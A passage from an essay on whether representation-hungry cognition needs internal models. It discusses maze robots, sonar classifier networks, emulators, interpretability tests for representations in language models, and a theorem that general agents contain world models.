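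The argument depends on treating what the robots do and what people do as the same task. Brooks's robot turns away when an echo comes back quickly. It doesn't need to know whether the obstacle is small and near or large and further off, because it only has to keep its distance from the nearest surface. It also moves slowly enough for the next sonar reading to arrive in time. A representationalist can accept that the robot manages without stand-ins and still deny that anyone has explained, in the same terms, how a person catches a ball. This answer fits Clark and Toribio's continuum. Facchin does show that their two conditions cover a great deal of everyday perception, so "representation-hungry" can't be a synonym for "intellectual".

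One response would be to narrow the class of representation-hungry problems. In 2025 the philosopher J. D. Grayot proposed redefining it around "truly complex cognition", a phrase from Grayot's title. Facchin objects to this sort of move, and dismisses Grayot's proposal in a footnote, because Clark and Toribio spent about two pages explaining that they meant problems with absent and abstract targets. This objection concerns how to read their 1994 article, not whether a narrower class would make a better challenge. On that question, Facchin says only that opponents of representation have already offered accounts of pretence, arithmetic, imagination and decision-making.

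Enrico Petracca, whose work on social cognition the Austrian research institute KLI summarised in 2024, raises a different doubt about narrowing. Petracca questions whether anyone can sort cognitive phenomena by how complex or representation-hungry they are. Psychologists who study social judgement often distinguish quick, automatic processes from slow, deliberate ones, and in their models a task's complexity seems distinct from what it demands of the person performing it. If so, researchers cannot reliably use any list of representation-hungry tasks, broad or narrow, to tell which mechanisms contain representations.

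### Catching the 17.30 train

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, try to meet the challenge that Facchin tries to dissolve. They build on affordances, Gibson's term for the possibilities for action that surroundings offer a creature with the right skills. A chair affords sitting, or burning if someone needs a fire. Affordances also nest inside one another. A library affords an afternoon of quiet reading, and its door handle affords opening the door, which takes a second. A skilled person is ready for many affordances at once. An expert ice climber, for example, prepares for the whole route as she reaches for the next hold.

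Kiverstein and Rietveld's main example is someone at the office who has to catch the 17.30 train to be home for dinner. The train is absent, since it is across town and has not yet left. Yet all afternoon the person deals with things that are present, such as a watch, the office door and the usual streets to the station, and the longer activity of getting home constrains each shorter one. Kiverstein and Rietveld see no point at which the person turns away from the surroundings to reason about an inner substitute for the train. Their argument needs three premises. The first is that representation-hungry tasks seem to call for representation because they seem to involve reasoning cut off from the environment. The second is that dealing with something absent is actually a long activity, each part of which responds to something present. The third is that responding skilfully to what is present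 requires no representation.

A commuter who has taken that train for ten years may well fit this description. But everyone in the office can see that the clock shows 17.05, and only one person gets up to leave. If that person is making a single trip to an unfamiliar town, no habit links seeing 17.05 to leaving. The person must have retained something about the train since booking the ticket, which is the point Schlosser makes about the holiday in April.

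Imagination is even harder to explain without representations, because the surroundings may contribute nothing. Kiverstein and Rietveld take their test case from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who pictured his childhood home in New Jersey and described it to his readers, including the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. They suggest that Shapiro was pretending to look, re-enacting the readiness for action he once had in those rooms without making the movements. In their view, perception has no representational content, and re-enacting it does not add any.

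Degenaar and Myin had argued along the same lines in 2014 and offered some evidence. People who imagine an object tend to make, without noticing, some of the eye movements they would make if looking at it, and making random eye movements disrupts the image. Brain areas that serve perception are also active in imagery. This is good evidence that imagining reuses the machinery of seeing. It does not decide between the two sides, because this reuse is also part of the standard representational theories of imagery, in which perception builds a representation and imagination reactivates it.

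Kiverstein and Rietveld foresee the objection that Shapiro needs an inner model of the house to pretend to walk through it, and they reject it. A model carries information because its structure varies with the structure of what it models. In their view, Shapiro's pattern of readiness for action varies with the house, so there is no need to look for a model in his head. But they define a representation as a state that stands in for something in its absence and can be right or wrong about it. Suppose Shapiro is ready to turn left for the bathroom. That readiness is a state that guides what he writes while the house is far away, and it is wrong if the bathroom was on the right. It appears to meet their definition, whether or not anyone calls it a model. The same state may have represented nothing when he was a boy standing in the hall, since the house was there to guide him, but it can come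 to represent the house when the house is absent.

They admit that their framework still lacks the details. On abstract thought, they say little more than that children learn to notice irregular patterns of similarity by talking with adults. They also limit their claims to living things, which maintain themselves and so have purposes of their own. They hold that computational systems, which get their goals from outside, have to rely on internal representations, so a representation inside a machine would not count against their theory of minds.

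### Mechanisms without content

The philosopher Matej Kohár disputes the idea that content explains anything. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts that produce something, what each part does and how they fit together. Kohár (2023) asks whether the content of a state can play any role in such an explanation, and uses the mechanistic account to defend a view of neuroscience without representations. *The Scaling-Up Problem from a Mechanistic Point of View* (2025) turns to higher cognition. The challenge is also called "scaling up" because it is about whether explanations that work for simple behaviour extend to complex thought. Facchin counts Kohár's appeal to non-representational mechanisms among the attempts that have so far failed to convince representationalists.

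A car's low-fuel light illustrates the difficulty of giving content a role in explanation. A low voltage turns on the lamp whether the tank is nearly empty, the float has stuck, or a mechanic has produced the same voltage with a battery on a workbench. An engineer can explain how the lamp comes on by citing the voltage, the wire and the lamp. Adding that the voltage represents an empty tank introduces no new part or activity. If the best explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic, and content is neither a part nor an activity, then those explanations need only the vehicles, the physical states that carry the content, even when a person is thinking about something remote.

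A defender of content can reply that there is more than one thing to explain. The voltage explains why the lamp lights, but not why drivers who trust the lamp seldom run out of petrol, or why one driver did run out on the day the float stuck. To explain those facts, one has to mention the tank and say whether the voltage represented it correctly. Kohár discusses this type of reply under the name "dual-explananda defence" (an explanandum is a thing to be explained).

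Others deny that mechanisms and representations compete. *Explaining cognitive phenomena with internal representations* sets out conditions that a mechanistic explanation must meet to count as genuinely representational. On this approach, some mechanisms will meet the conditions and others, like the piece of iron, will not. Whether a mechanism meets them depends on what its parts do, so a description of its task cannot settle the question.

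## Simple systems that handle absent or abstract targets

Chemero cites a model of imagined action against Clark and Toribio, and Facchin cites maze robots and a sonar network. These systems are all simple enough to examine part by part, so we can check how much of the task each one explains.

### Judging whether a rod will reach

Clark counted thinking about the outcome of an imagined action as a representation-hungry problem. To study a simple example, van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager (2000), in *The Dynamics of Simple Prediction*, handed people wooden rods and asked whether they could touch a distant cylinder with each one. Participants answered without trying and got no feedback. The cylinder was 75 cm beyond each participant's maximum reach, so only rods longer than that would do. The rods ranged from 57 to 91.5 cm in steps of 1.5 cm, a difference too small to notice from one trial to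 the next. In some runs the rods grew steadily longer and then shorter, in others the reverse, and in others they came in random order.

The obvious explanation is that people build a model of the scene, imagine the reach and read off the result. Van Rooij and colleagues instead described the judgement as a ball settling into a valley, in a landscape whose height is

V(x) = kx − ½x² + ¼x⁴

Here x is the state of the judgement and k tilts the landscape. One valley corresponds to "yes" and the other to "no". The valleys lie where the slope, k − x + x³, is zero. When k is between about −0.385 and +0.385, there are two valleys with a hill between them, and either answer is stable. Below that range only the "no" valley remains, and above it only the "yes" valley.

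As the rods get longer, k rises, but a ball in the "no" valley stays there until the valley disappears at +0.385. On the way back, it stays in "yes" until −0.385. The model therefore predicts that people will cling to their last answer and change it late, an effect called hysteresis. A second equation works against this:

k = λ + (N_no − N_yes)S

λ rises with the length of the rod, the two N terms grow as the person repeats each answer, and S is the strength of the repetition effect in that person. Repeating "no" pushes k up and so brings "yes" closer. Suppose that repetition has added 0.6 to k by the time of the switch on the way up, and has subtracted 0.6 by the time of the switch on the way down. The "no" valley then disappears at λ = −0.215 and the "yes" valley at λ = +0.215. The person now changes to "yes" at a shorter rod than the one at which they change back to "no", which van Rooij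 and colleagues call enhanced contrast. Only a push of exactly 0.385 would put both changes at the same rod, so that result should be rare.

Van Rooij and colleagues excluded two of the fourteen participants, who overestimated their reach so much that even the shortest rods did not change their answer. The other twelve switched to "yes" at 66.9 cm on average as the rods got longer, and to "no" at 70.7 cm as they got shorter. Enhanced contrast appeared in 66 paired runs, hysteresis in 20, and a change at the same rod in 6. The model also predicts more contrast when people have said "yes" many times before the rods start getting shorter. Because people overestimated their reach, "yes" was the more common answer, and contrast was indeed more frequent in runs that went up and then down (37, against 29 in the reverse order). In the random runs, people tended to repeat their previous answer, as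 the model also predicts.

The results are in the direction the model predicts, but van Rooij and colleagues made no numerical predictions because they could not measure S, which may change during a session. The model can produce any of the three patterns, given a suitable value of S, so no single run could have counted against it. The evidence for it is how often each pattern occurred.

A representationalist can explain the order effects too. Suppose a person estimates the rod's reach and compares it with the distance to the table. A 69 cm rod may still seem long after a series of shorter rods and short after a series of longer ones, which would produce the same contrast. Van Rooij and colleagues refer to two older theories, adaptation-level theory and range-frequency theory, in which a person's judgement of an item depends partly on the other items they have encountered. They conclude that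 such predictions do not depend on "stable representational structures", but a representation that shifts with recent experience would not be stable in that sense.

A more serious objection is that the equations include the length of the rod but not the length of the arm or the distance to the table. If someone moved the table back half a metre, people would presumably reject rods they had just accepted. To reproduce this, the modeller would have to reset the relation between rod length and λ by hand. The model describes how a person moves between two answers once something in the person has related rod, arm and distance, but it does not explain that relation. An opponent of representation could reply that the person sees the table and feels the rod, so nothing has to stand in for either. That may be right, but then everything that determines the answer is present, and the task is a poor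 example of a representation-hungry problem. Chemero cites the longer account of the work, *A non-representational approach to imagined action* (2002), as a counterexample, and it rests on the same kind of task.

### Robots that store a cue in their position

Mazes are a better test because the relevant cue can be absent when a robot has to act on it. In the simplest version, the robot passes a marker on one side of a corridor and must later turn to that side at a T-junction, where it can no longer see the marker. It can do this without remembering the side, by driving towards the marker while it is visible and then following the nearest wall, which leads it round the correct corner.

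Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, made the problem harder. Their simulated robots drove past two green markers and then came to two junctions. The side each marker was on showed the correct turn at the corresponding junction, so there were four possible destinations. The robots' networks evolved through random changes, with better performers replacing worse ones. The simplest networks connected the sensors directly to the motors and always responded in the same way to the same input. The best of these memoryless robots succeeded in 71.7 per cent of trials, compared with the 25 per cent expected from a robot that always went to the same destination.

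The robot did this by letting each marker shift its path. It reached the junction close to the right-hand wall after two markers on the right, and near the middle after one on the right and one on the left. It turned right in both cases, but from different positions, so it entered the next corridor on the right side in one case and on the left in the other. That position then determined the second turn. Carvalho and Nolfi could predict the robot's destination with 84 per cent accuracy from its position and heading 40 cm before the first junction.

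They also moved robots sideways into a position that belonged to a different destination. The memoryless robot almost always went to the destination that matched its new position. This test has the same logic as activation patching.

Other robots had inner neurons whose activity depended partly on their own activity a moment earlier. The best of these succeeded in 92.8 per cent of trials, or 96.3 per cent if the inner neurons were also connected to one another. These robots also relied on their position. But when Carvalho and Nolfi displaced the robot with interconnected neurons, it still found its original destination 60 per cent of the time, so its inner state carried some record of the markers. The record faded quickly. If the robot was held still for one second after the displacement, it recovered 20 per cent of the time, and after three seconds it never recovered. While the record lasted,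 it was a crude stand-in for the markers, since it guided the robot when they were out of sight and the robot's position was misleading.

One could also call the memoryless robot's position a stand-in, because four positions correspond to four pairs of markers and guide the robot accordingly. But that answer concedes much of Facchin's point, since this stand-in is outside the robot's network. A better answer is that the method was unreliable, because the memoryless robot went to the wrong place more than half the time when the markers were on the left and then the right.

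Carvalho and Nolfi's results also suggest that using the world and using inner states don't simply compete, since using position seems to have helped evolution find the solutions that also used inner states. In corridors only 29 cm wide, the robots, which were 17 cm across, had no room to store a cue in their position. Most of those with inner neurons didn't develop a better memory to compensate, and learned to reach only one of the four destinations.

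Facchin groups these robots with an earlier one from a 2005 paper by Simon Bovet and Rolf Pfeifer, *Emergence of delayed reward learning from sensorimotor coordination*. He describes both as encoding information in their position relative to the walls, but Bovet's robot did not learn this way. *Robots with Self-Developing Brains* (Bovet, 2007) describes a robot mouse whose whiskers touch a transparent cylinder at the junction, on the side where a reward lies. The cue is present when the robot turns, and the delay comes between the turn and the reward. The puzzle is how the robot can learn to follow the cue when it has kept no record of the cue or of its own turn by the time the reward arrives.

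Bovet's explanation depends on a coloured wall that the robot's camera can see:

1. Suppose the robot happens to turn left and finds the reward. The coloured wall is then on its right, and its network links the reward to that view.
2. On the next trial, a constant drive for reward activates that view as a desired image. The difference between the desired image and the current one makes the robot turn left again.
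3. The reward stays on the same side for three trials at a time, so repeating a successful turn usually works. The robot therefore often turns left just after touching the cylinder on its left.
4. The network gradually links the touch directly to the turn, and the robot begins to follow the cue.

In one maze, the robot made its last error within the first 24 trials and then turned correctly in the next 24. It could not have learned the task without the camera, even though the camera's view contained no information about where the reward was.

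Bovet claims that the robot needs no working memory, meaning a record of recent events, but it may still need a representation. The desired image is a state inside the robot that corresponds to a view it does not yet have, and the robot turns to bring that view about. This looks very much like Haugeland's stand-in, so Facchin's case is stronger if it rests on Carvalho and Nolfi's memoryless robot alone.

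### Rocks, mines and hidden units

Facchin's most detailed example concerns an abstract target. In 1988 R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained networks to tell whether a sonar echo came from a metal cylinder, standing in for a mine, or from a rock of similar shape. No single feature of an echo distinguishes the two. Facchin argues that a network with no hidden layer can still classify the echoes "with a high degree of accuracy". He locates a network's representations in its hidden layers, so by his standard this network has none. He concludes that the signal alone must contain enough information for the task.

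The documentation of the data, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, maintained by Scott Fahlman, lists 208 echoes in the original set, 111 from the cylinder and 97 from rocks. Each is described by 60 numbers for the energy in different frequency bands. Gorman and Sejnowski tested each network on echoes left out of its training. In one series they divided the echoes at random, and in the other they chose training and test halves that covered a similar range of angles.

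| Hidden units | Correct on new echoes, random division (%) | Correct on new echoes, balanced division (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 84.7 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 84.5 | 89.2 |

The network without hidden units had clearly learned something, since it scored above the 53 per cent that answering "mine" every time would give. But it made far more mistakes than the networks with hidden units. In the balanced series, twelve hidden units reduced the error rate from 26.9 to 9.6 per cent. In the random series, the gain was smaller and scores varied a good deal between test sets. Three trained people scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have heard details of the sound that the 60 numbers leave out.

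Some of the gap reflects poor training. *An optimal linear separator for the Sonar Signals Classification task* (Torres-Moreno and Gordon, 2009) reports weights with which a single unit, with no hidden layer, classifies all 208 echoes correctly. This is unlikely to be an accident, because by a standard counting formula for points in 60 dimensions, a single unit could separate fewer than one in a billion random labellings of 208 echoes. It could separate about 96 per cent of random labellings of 104 echoes, the size of the usual training half, so success on that half alone would mean little.

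This result supports Facchin because it shows that a weighted sum of the 60 numbers is enough to sort these particular echoes. But Torres-Moreno and Gordon found the weights using the correct answers for all 208 echoes. When they trained a single unit on one half of the data, it got 19.2 per cent of the other half wrong, and when they swapped the halves, 23.1 per cent. These error rates are lower than that of Gorman and Sejnowski's network without hidden units, but about twice that of their best network. These experiments therefore suggest that hidden units help with classifying new echoes.

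A further problem with Facchin's inference is that the hidden layer receives the same 60 numbers and cannot add information about the echo. Whenever the larger network gets an echo right, the information was already in the signal. Removing the hidden layer therefore tests whether a simple weighted sum can use the information in the form in which it arrives. Clark and Toribio raised this question about abstract targets, and they expected a system to reshape the input space when the answer was no. If such reshaping helps, hidden units should improve performance, as they did here.

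A representationalist might instead look for representations in the smaller network's connection weights. Facchin answers that weights stay fixed while the network runs, so they don't track the current echo, and that each weight helps classify many different things, so weights don't correspond to those things one to one. This seems right, but if a network's representations are in its hidden activity, then the networks with representations did better at his chosen task, which is awkward for him. He can still say that the environment supplies more than Clark and Toribio assumed, which is all his argument strictly needs. The example also doesn't show how a system could handle absent targets, because the echo is present throughout.

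### More steps and more possible futures

A robot can distinguish only a limited number of positions in a corridor. Two markers gave Carvalho and Nolfi's robots four destinations, but ten would give 1,024. Carvalho and Nolfi varied one robot's position over 80 cm in a test, and dividing that distance among 1,024 destinations would leave less than a millimetre for each. A robot could also use its heading, or leave marks on the floor as some wasps do. But marks record where the robot has been, and many problems depend on what would happen on routes it hasn't taken. The robot could try all of these routes if mistakes only wasted time, but in a puzzle where a crate pushed into a corner can never come out, a single trial can make the problem unsolvable.

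The number of possible futures also grows quickly. A player with 30 options at each of four moves faces 810,000 sequences. The rod model has two valleys because people had two answers to choose from. A dynamical system can have many more, but something would have to shape the landscape so that the ball settled on a good sequence, and λ does not explain how that shaping happens even for a single reach.

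A network without hidden units has a different limit. It adds up its inputs, so each one changes the output by an amount that doesn't depend on the others. In chess, this means it can't make a bishop's contribution depend on whether a pawn blocks its attack on the enemy queen. Hidden layers remove this limit, and a network with enough of them can learn good responses to a vast range of positions, including many that weren't in its training data. Cached responses of this kind are a much more serious alternative to internal models than wall-following is, and they could produce the same moves as a network that plans.

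## What an internal model would have to do

### Moving a wall in a small maze

An agent with an internal model and an agent with a cached response can behave identically until something changes. Imagine a maze with one junction and two corridors that lead to the same food, with a wall across the right-hand corridor. After a few hundred runs, two agents turn left at the junction every time. One of them has a cached response that links the junction to a left turn. The other has an internal model of what each action leads to:

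| Where the agent is | What it does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | Turns left | Enters left corridor |
| Junction | Turns right | Enters right corridor |
| Left corridor | Walks on | Reaches food |
| Right corridor | Walks on | Hits wall |

The agent with the model works out that turning left leads to the food and turning right leads to a wall, so it turns left, even though none of the four entries is an instruction to do so.

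Both agents now watch through a window as the experimenter moves the wall from the right corridor to the left one. When they return to the junction, they can't see the wall. The agent with the model has swapped the outcomes in the last two rows, so it turns right at the first attempt, although no right turn has ever brought it food. The agent with the cached response turns left, because watching the wall move didn't change the link between the junction and the left turn. It will keep turning left until enough failures weaken that link.

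The test works only if the agents see the wall move. Otherwise both turn left and hit it, because the agent with a model is using an outdated one. The next run is weak evidence too, because an agent with no model might switch sides after every failure.

The test is also weaker for a network that receives a picture of the whole maze as input. Such a network could have learned to turn right whenever there is a wall on the left, and two links of that kind cover every case in this maze. A maze with twenty possible wall positions has more than a million layouts, too many to learn one by one, but a network can still treat a new layout like similar ones from its training. Moving a wall then distinguishes a network that uses an internal model from one that relies on learned links only if the most similar training layouts called for a different move.

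Researchers can also change the agent's internals instead of the maze. If they swap the outcomes in the last two rows of the table, the agent with the model should turn right. The agent with the cached response has no such entries to swap. An agent could also have both a model and a habit that overrides it. A probe would then detect the wall's new position in the agent's model, but the agent would still turn left.

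### Emulators

In 1999, Clark and the philosopher Rick Grush described a minimal kind of internal model, which they called an emulator. The University of Edinburgh's *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on their paper, introduces it through the problem of fast reaching. Signals from the muscles and joints take at least 200 to 500 milliseconds to affect a movement, yet people seem to correct a fast reach within its first 70 milliseconds. Chemical plants have a similar problem, because a reaction can go wrong before the sensors detect it.

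An emulator is a circuit that predicts the feedback before it arrives:

1. The brain sends a command to the arm and a copy of the command to the emulator.
2. From the arm's starting state and the copied command, the emulator computes what feedback the arm should soon produce.
3. The brain uses this prediction to correct the movement, without waiting for the real feedback.

Parts of the emulator stand in for parts of the arm. In some simple demonstration networks, for example, one unit stood for the angle of the elbow.

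If the brain blocks the command to the muscles but still sends the copy, the arm stays still and the same circuit's prediction becomes an imagined movement. Bartlett Mel's 1986 robot did something similar with vision. As it moved around a simulated world of wire-frame shapes, a network learned to predict the next image from the current image and the motor command. The robot could then shut off its visual input and its movement, keep issuing commands, and produce the series of views it would have had while moving around an object. *The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) develops the idea into a single account of motor control, imagery and perception.

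An internal model has to do more than detect features. An emulator takes an action as input, and it can keep working without a signal from the thing it stands in for. A dog detector takes no action as input, so it can't be used to work out what the dog would do if someone threw a stick.

An emulator that always ran slightly ahead of a real movement, and could never run without one, would be a borderline case. The Edinburgh slides accept that we would need a reason to say that its states stand in for the arm rather than merely carry information about it. They draw the more interesting line where a creature can disconnect the circuit and use it to plan. A game-playing network is never disconnected in quite this way, because its input always includes the current position. The nearest equivalent is an inner state for a position that is not on the board, computed from a move nobody has made. This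 seems to meet the purpose of requiring disconnection, since no signal from such a position could guide the network directly.

Van Gelder's followers might object that an emulator is one more dynamical system, and that calling its states representations adds nothing. According to the slides, however, the elbow unit's role explains why it has the connections it has. Describing states as stand-ins also identifies what very different circuits have in common, since even a look-up table could serve as an emulator. This last point is useful for the maze, where both agents could store what they had learned in a table. The tables would differ in content, because a cached response links a situation to an action, whereas a model links a situation and an action to an outcome.

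### Three conditions for a representation

An experimenter who suspects that a network contains such a model still has to show that particular activations represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers widely accept and turns them into experiments on language models:

- Information: the activations carry information about some property.
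- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding's example involves BERT, a language model trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If a probe can read parts of speech from BERT's activations, the information condition is met. If removing this information made BERT's judgements worse, that would be evidence that BERT uses it. The experimenter could then alter the activations for this sentence until the probe read "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then accepted the sentence, its original activations had probably misrepresented the word. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches experiments to Harding's conditions in the same way.

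The information condition has an exact form. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once h is known. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z | h), so it gives a minimum for the information. For example, if a word is equally likely to belong to any of four classes, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A probe with an error of 0.5 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 1.5 bits. A probe that fails shows much less, because the information might be there in a form it can't read.

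It is harder to establish that the network uses the information, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the activations. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that reduces the information available to every successful probe of a kind the later layers could plausibly resemble, while leaving everything else in the activations unchanged. If an experimenter removed the part of speech of "waltzes" but also damaged the word's meaning, a worse judgement would do little to show that the network had used the part of speech. Real experiments only approximate this standard.

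Not everyone accepts the misrepresentation condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for the study of beliefs. Harding keeps it because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. It seems worth keeping for look-ahead too. If a state stands in for a future move, putting the wrong move into that state should lead the network to make a choice that would suit that move.

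Harding describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a definition. The conditions also don't require the property to be absent, so a dog detector can meet all three without doing what an emulator does.

### Causal abstraction

Harding's conditions apply to one inner state at a time, but an internal model needs several that work together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a way of comparing a network with a complete algorithm. They start with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for the task has three steps:

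1. Set B₁ to 1 if the shapes match and to 0 if they don't.
2. Set B₂ to 1 if the faces match and to 0 if they don't.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal, and "no" otherwise.

With two diamonds and two smiling faces, B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the answer is "yes". If someone forced B₂ to 0 and left B₁ alone, the answer would be "no". A network implements the algorithm only if some part of it corresponds to B₂, so that making the equivalent change there also turns the answer to "no". When every variable has a counterpart like this, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that still gives the right results when someone intervenes.

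Geiger and colleagues include a small hand-built network in which this is easy to see. Let x₃ and x₄ be the two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown. Two hidden units compute

max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Both units are 0 when the faces match, and one of them is 1 when the faces differ. Together they play the role of B₂. Suppose an experimenter records their values, 1 and 0, during a run with one smile and one frown, and patches them into the run with two smiles. The answer changes from "yes" to "no", although the faces in the input still match. The pair meets all of Harding's conditions, since it carries information about the faces, the network uses it, and the patch makes it wrong.

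In a network that had learned this task, however, researchers found no group of neurons that matched B₁ or B₂. The algorithm did fit when they treated weighted combinations of many neurons as the variables, which amounts to rotating the activation space and measuring along new axes.

This raises the question of how much rearrangement to allow. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any one-to-one rearrangement is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task, under fairly mild conditions on its size and layers. The test would then rule out none of those algorithms. Geiger and colleagues think that prediction can make the test informative again. If a child uses the three-step algorithm and can tell up from down, the child should also succeed when the experimenter replaces the faces with arrows. Similarly, a variable found in a network should help to predict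 what the network does with new inputs. They cite experiments on language models in which variables found with linear methods, such as rotation, helped to predict behaviour on altered versions of a task.

Causal abstraction also makes the claim that a network has a model of the maze more specific. An experimenter has to find one part of the network that stands in for where a left turn leads and another that stands in for what is at the end of the left corridor. Changing only the second part should then affect the choice at the junction without changing the first. A single state that pushes the network left or right would not meet this requirement.

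### A theorem about agents with many goals

All these tests require experiments on one network at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, try to prove that every sufficiently capable agent contains a world model, whatever the agent is made of. They present their theorem as an answer to Brooks's question of whether intelligent behaviour needs a learned model.

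"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says it covers learned simulators and video generators, among other things, and adds that a model only has to capture what matters for its purpose. Richens and colleagues use the term for a set of estimated probabilities. For every state s, action a and next state s′, the model gives the probability P that taking a in s leads to s′. This is the maze table with probabilities in its last column.

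The theorem assumes that:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the complete state, has at least two actions, and always responds in the same way to the same goal and history.
- Goals are sequences of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the depth n.
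- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The number δ is its failure rate.

Nothing here concerns how the agent works or how anyone trained it. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The permitted error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. Even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if its failure rate stays the same on very deep goals. But under the theorem, an agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the permitted error for a perfect agent with goals up to depth 101 is 0.014. This is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

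#### Recovering one probability

Suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. An investigator who doesn't know this probability asks the robot to push the door ten times, letting it close each time it opens. The robot must first raise one arm. If it raises its left arm, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it raises its right arm, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so the best it can do is choose the more likely outcome, and the arm it raises shows which one it chose.

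| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right arm |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right arm |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left arm |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left arm |

The investigator raises k one step at a time and finds that a perfect robot switches to its left arm at 7. Richens and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, giving an estimate of 6.5/10, or 0.65. This goal has a depth of 21, with one subgoal for the arm and two for each push. Their error bound, which they prove for the simpler estimate 7/10, is 0.14 at this depth and would be about 0.05 with a hundred pushes.

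A less capable robot yields a rougher estimate. If its failure rate is 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. The investigator can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover a model of the whole environment without looking inside the robot.

#### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem has an exception for agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is. If pulling a door is more likely to open it than pushing, the agent should pull, whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.7 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no limit on any of the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

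Brooks's robot, which turned away from whatever was too close, is roughly an agent of this kind, so the theorem doesn't show that his robots had hidden models. It does give a reason to doubt that the same approach could produce an agent with a wide range of long-term goals.

#### Tests and extensions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked well on average. However, these agents planned with explicit models, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent that has one. It did not test agents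 built without one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. A robot that chooses partly at random might raise either arm, but if one outcome is much more likely than the other, a capable robot must still choose it more than half the time. The investigator can therefore look for the value of k at which its preference changes. For the sticky door, with a hundred pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error rises from about 0.05 to about 0.07. Cifuentes requires a failure rate below 0.5 in this case. He also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

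#### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A variation on the robot example shows how large the difference is. Suppose someone stores the robot's first movement for each k from 1 to 10, with "right arm" up to 6 and "left arm" from 7 onwards. The investigator would again estimate 0.65, even though the responses are cached and nothing in the robot has to stand in for the door or the probability that it will open.

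One could reply that no real agent can store an answer for every goal, since, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent of limited size would probably do better to store one estimate for the door and work out its answers from that. This is a good reason to expect a model inside a very general agent, but it is not part of the proof, which uses only a small set of goals for each probability. A table could cover those.

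Richens and colleagues also argue that any such network must encode the model in its activations, because its choices depend on them. That is true of the activations from many runs taken together. In a single run, the network only has to choose between two alternatives, and the investigator, rather than the network, combined the ten answers into an estimate. A state that the network uses while choosing would have to be present during the run itself.

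They also argue that internal experiments risk circular reasoning, because researchers who alter a supposed model and expect the agent to adapt are already assuming that the agent has a causal model. This criticism would be fair if the experiments could not fail, but Huang and Chang's did. When they patched the activations from which a probe had read the count, the answer stayed the same.

Geiger and colleagues compare earlier theorems of this type with Sutter's result, since both infer an inner structure from success at a task. They view such results favourably, which narrow down the kinds of agent that could have produced a given performance. The general-agent theorem rules out agents with no information about the consequences of their actions, but it doesn't rule out agents with a very large store of cached responses.

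### Questions to ask of a network

Five questions help to decide whether a network that seems to plan has an internal model:

- What is absent? The network should depend on something that its input doesn't contain, such as a later move or an unwritten word.
- What do researchers find inside? A probe should be able to read the absent thing from the activations, and should do better than it would on the input alone.
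- Does the network use it? Changing the state should change the output as if the absent thing had been different, although critics may still call the state a mere causal mediator.
- Can it run ahead of events? The network should be able to work out the results of actions that nobody has taken, including some that it goes on to reject.
- Would a cached response do as well? The network should succeed in new situations where the habits that served it in training would lead it wrong.

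## A Sokoban player that was never taught to plan

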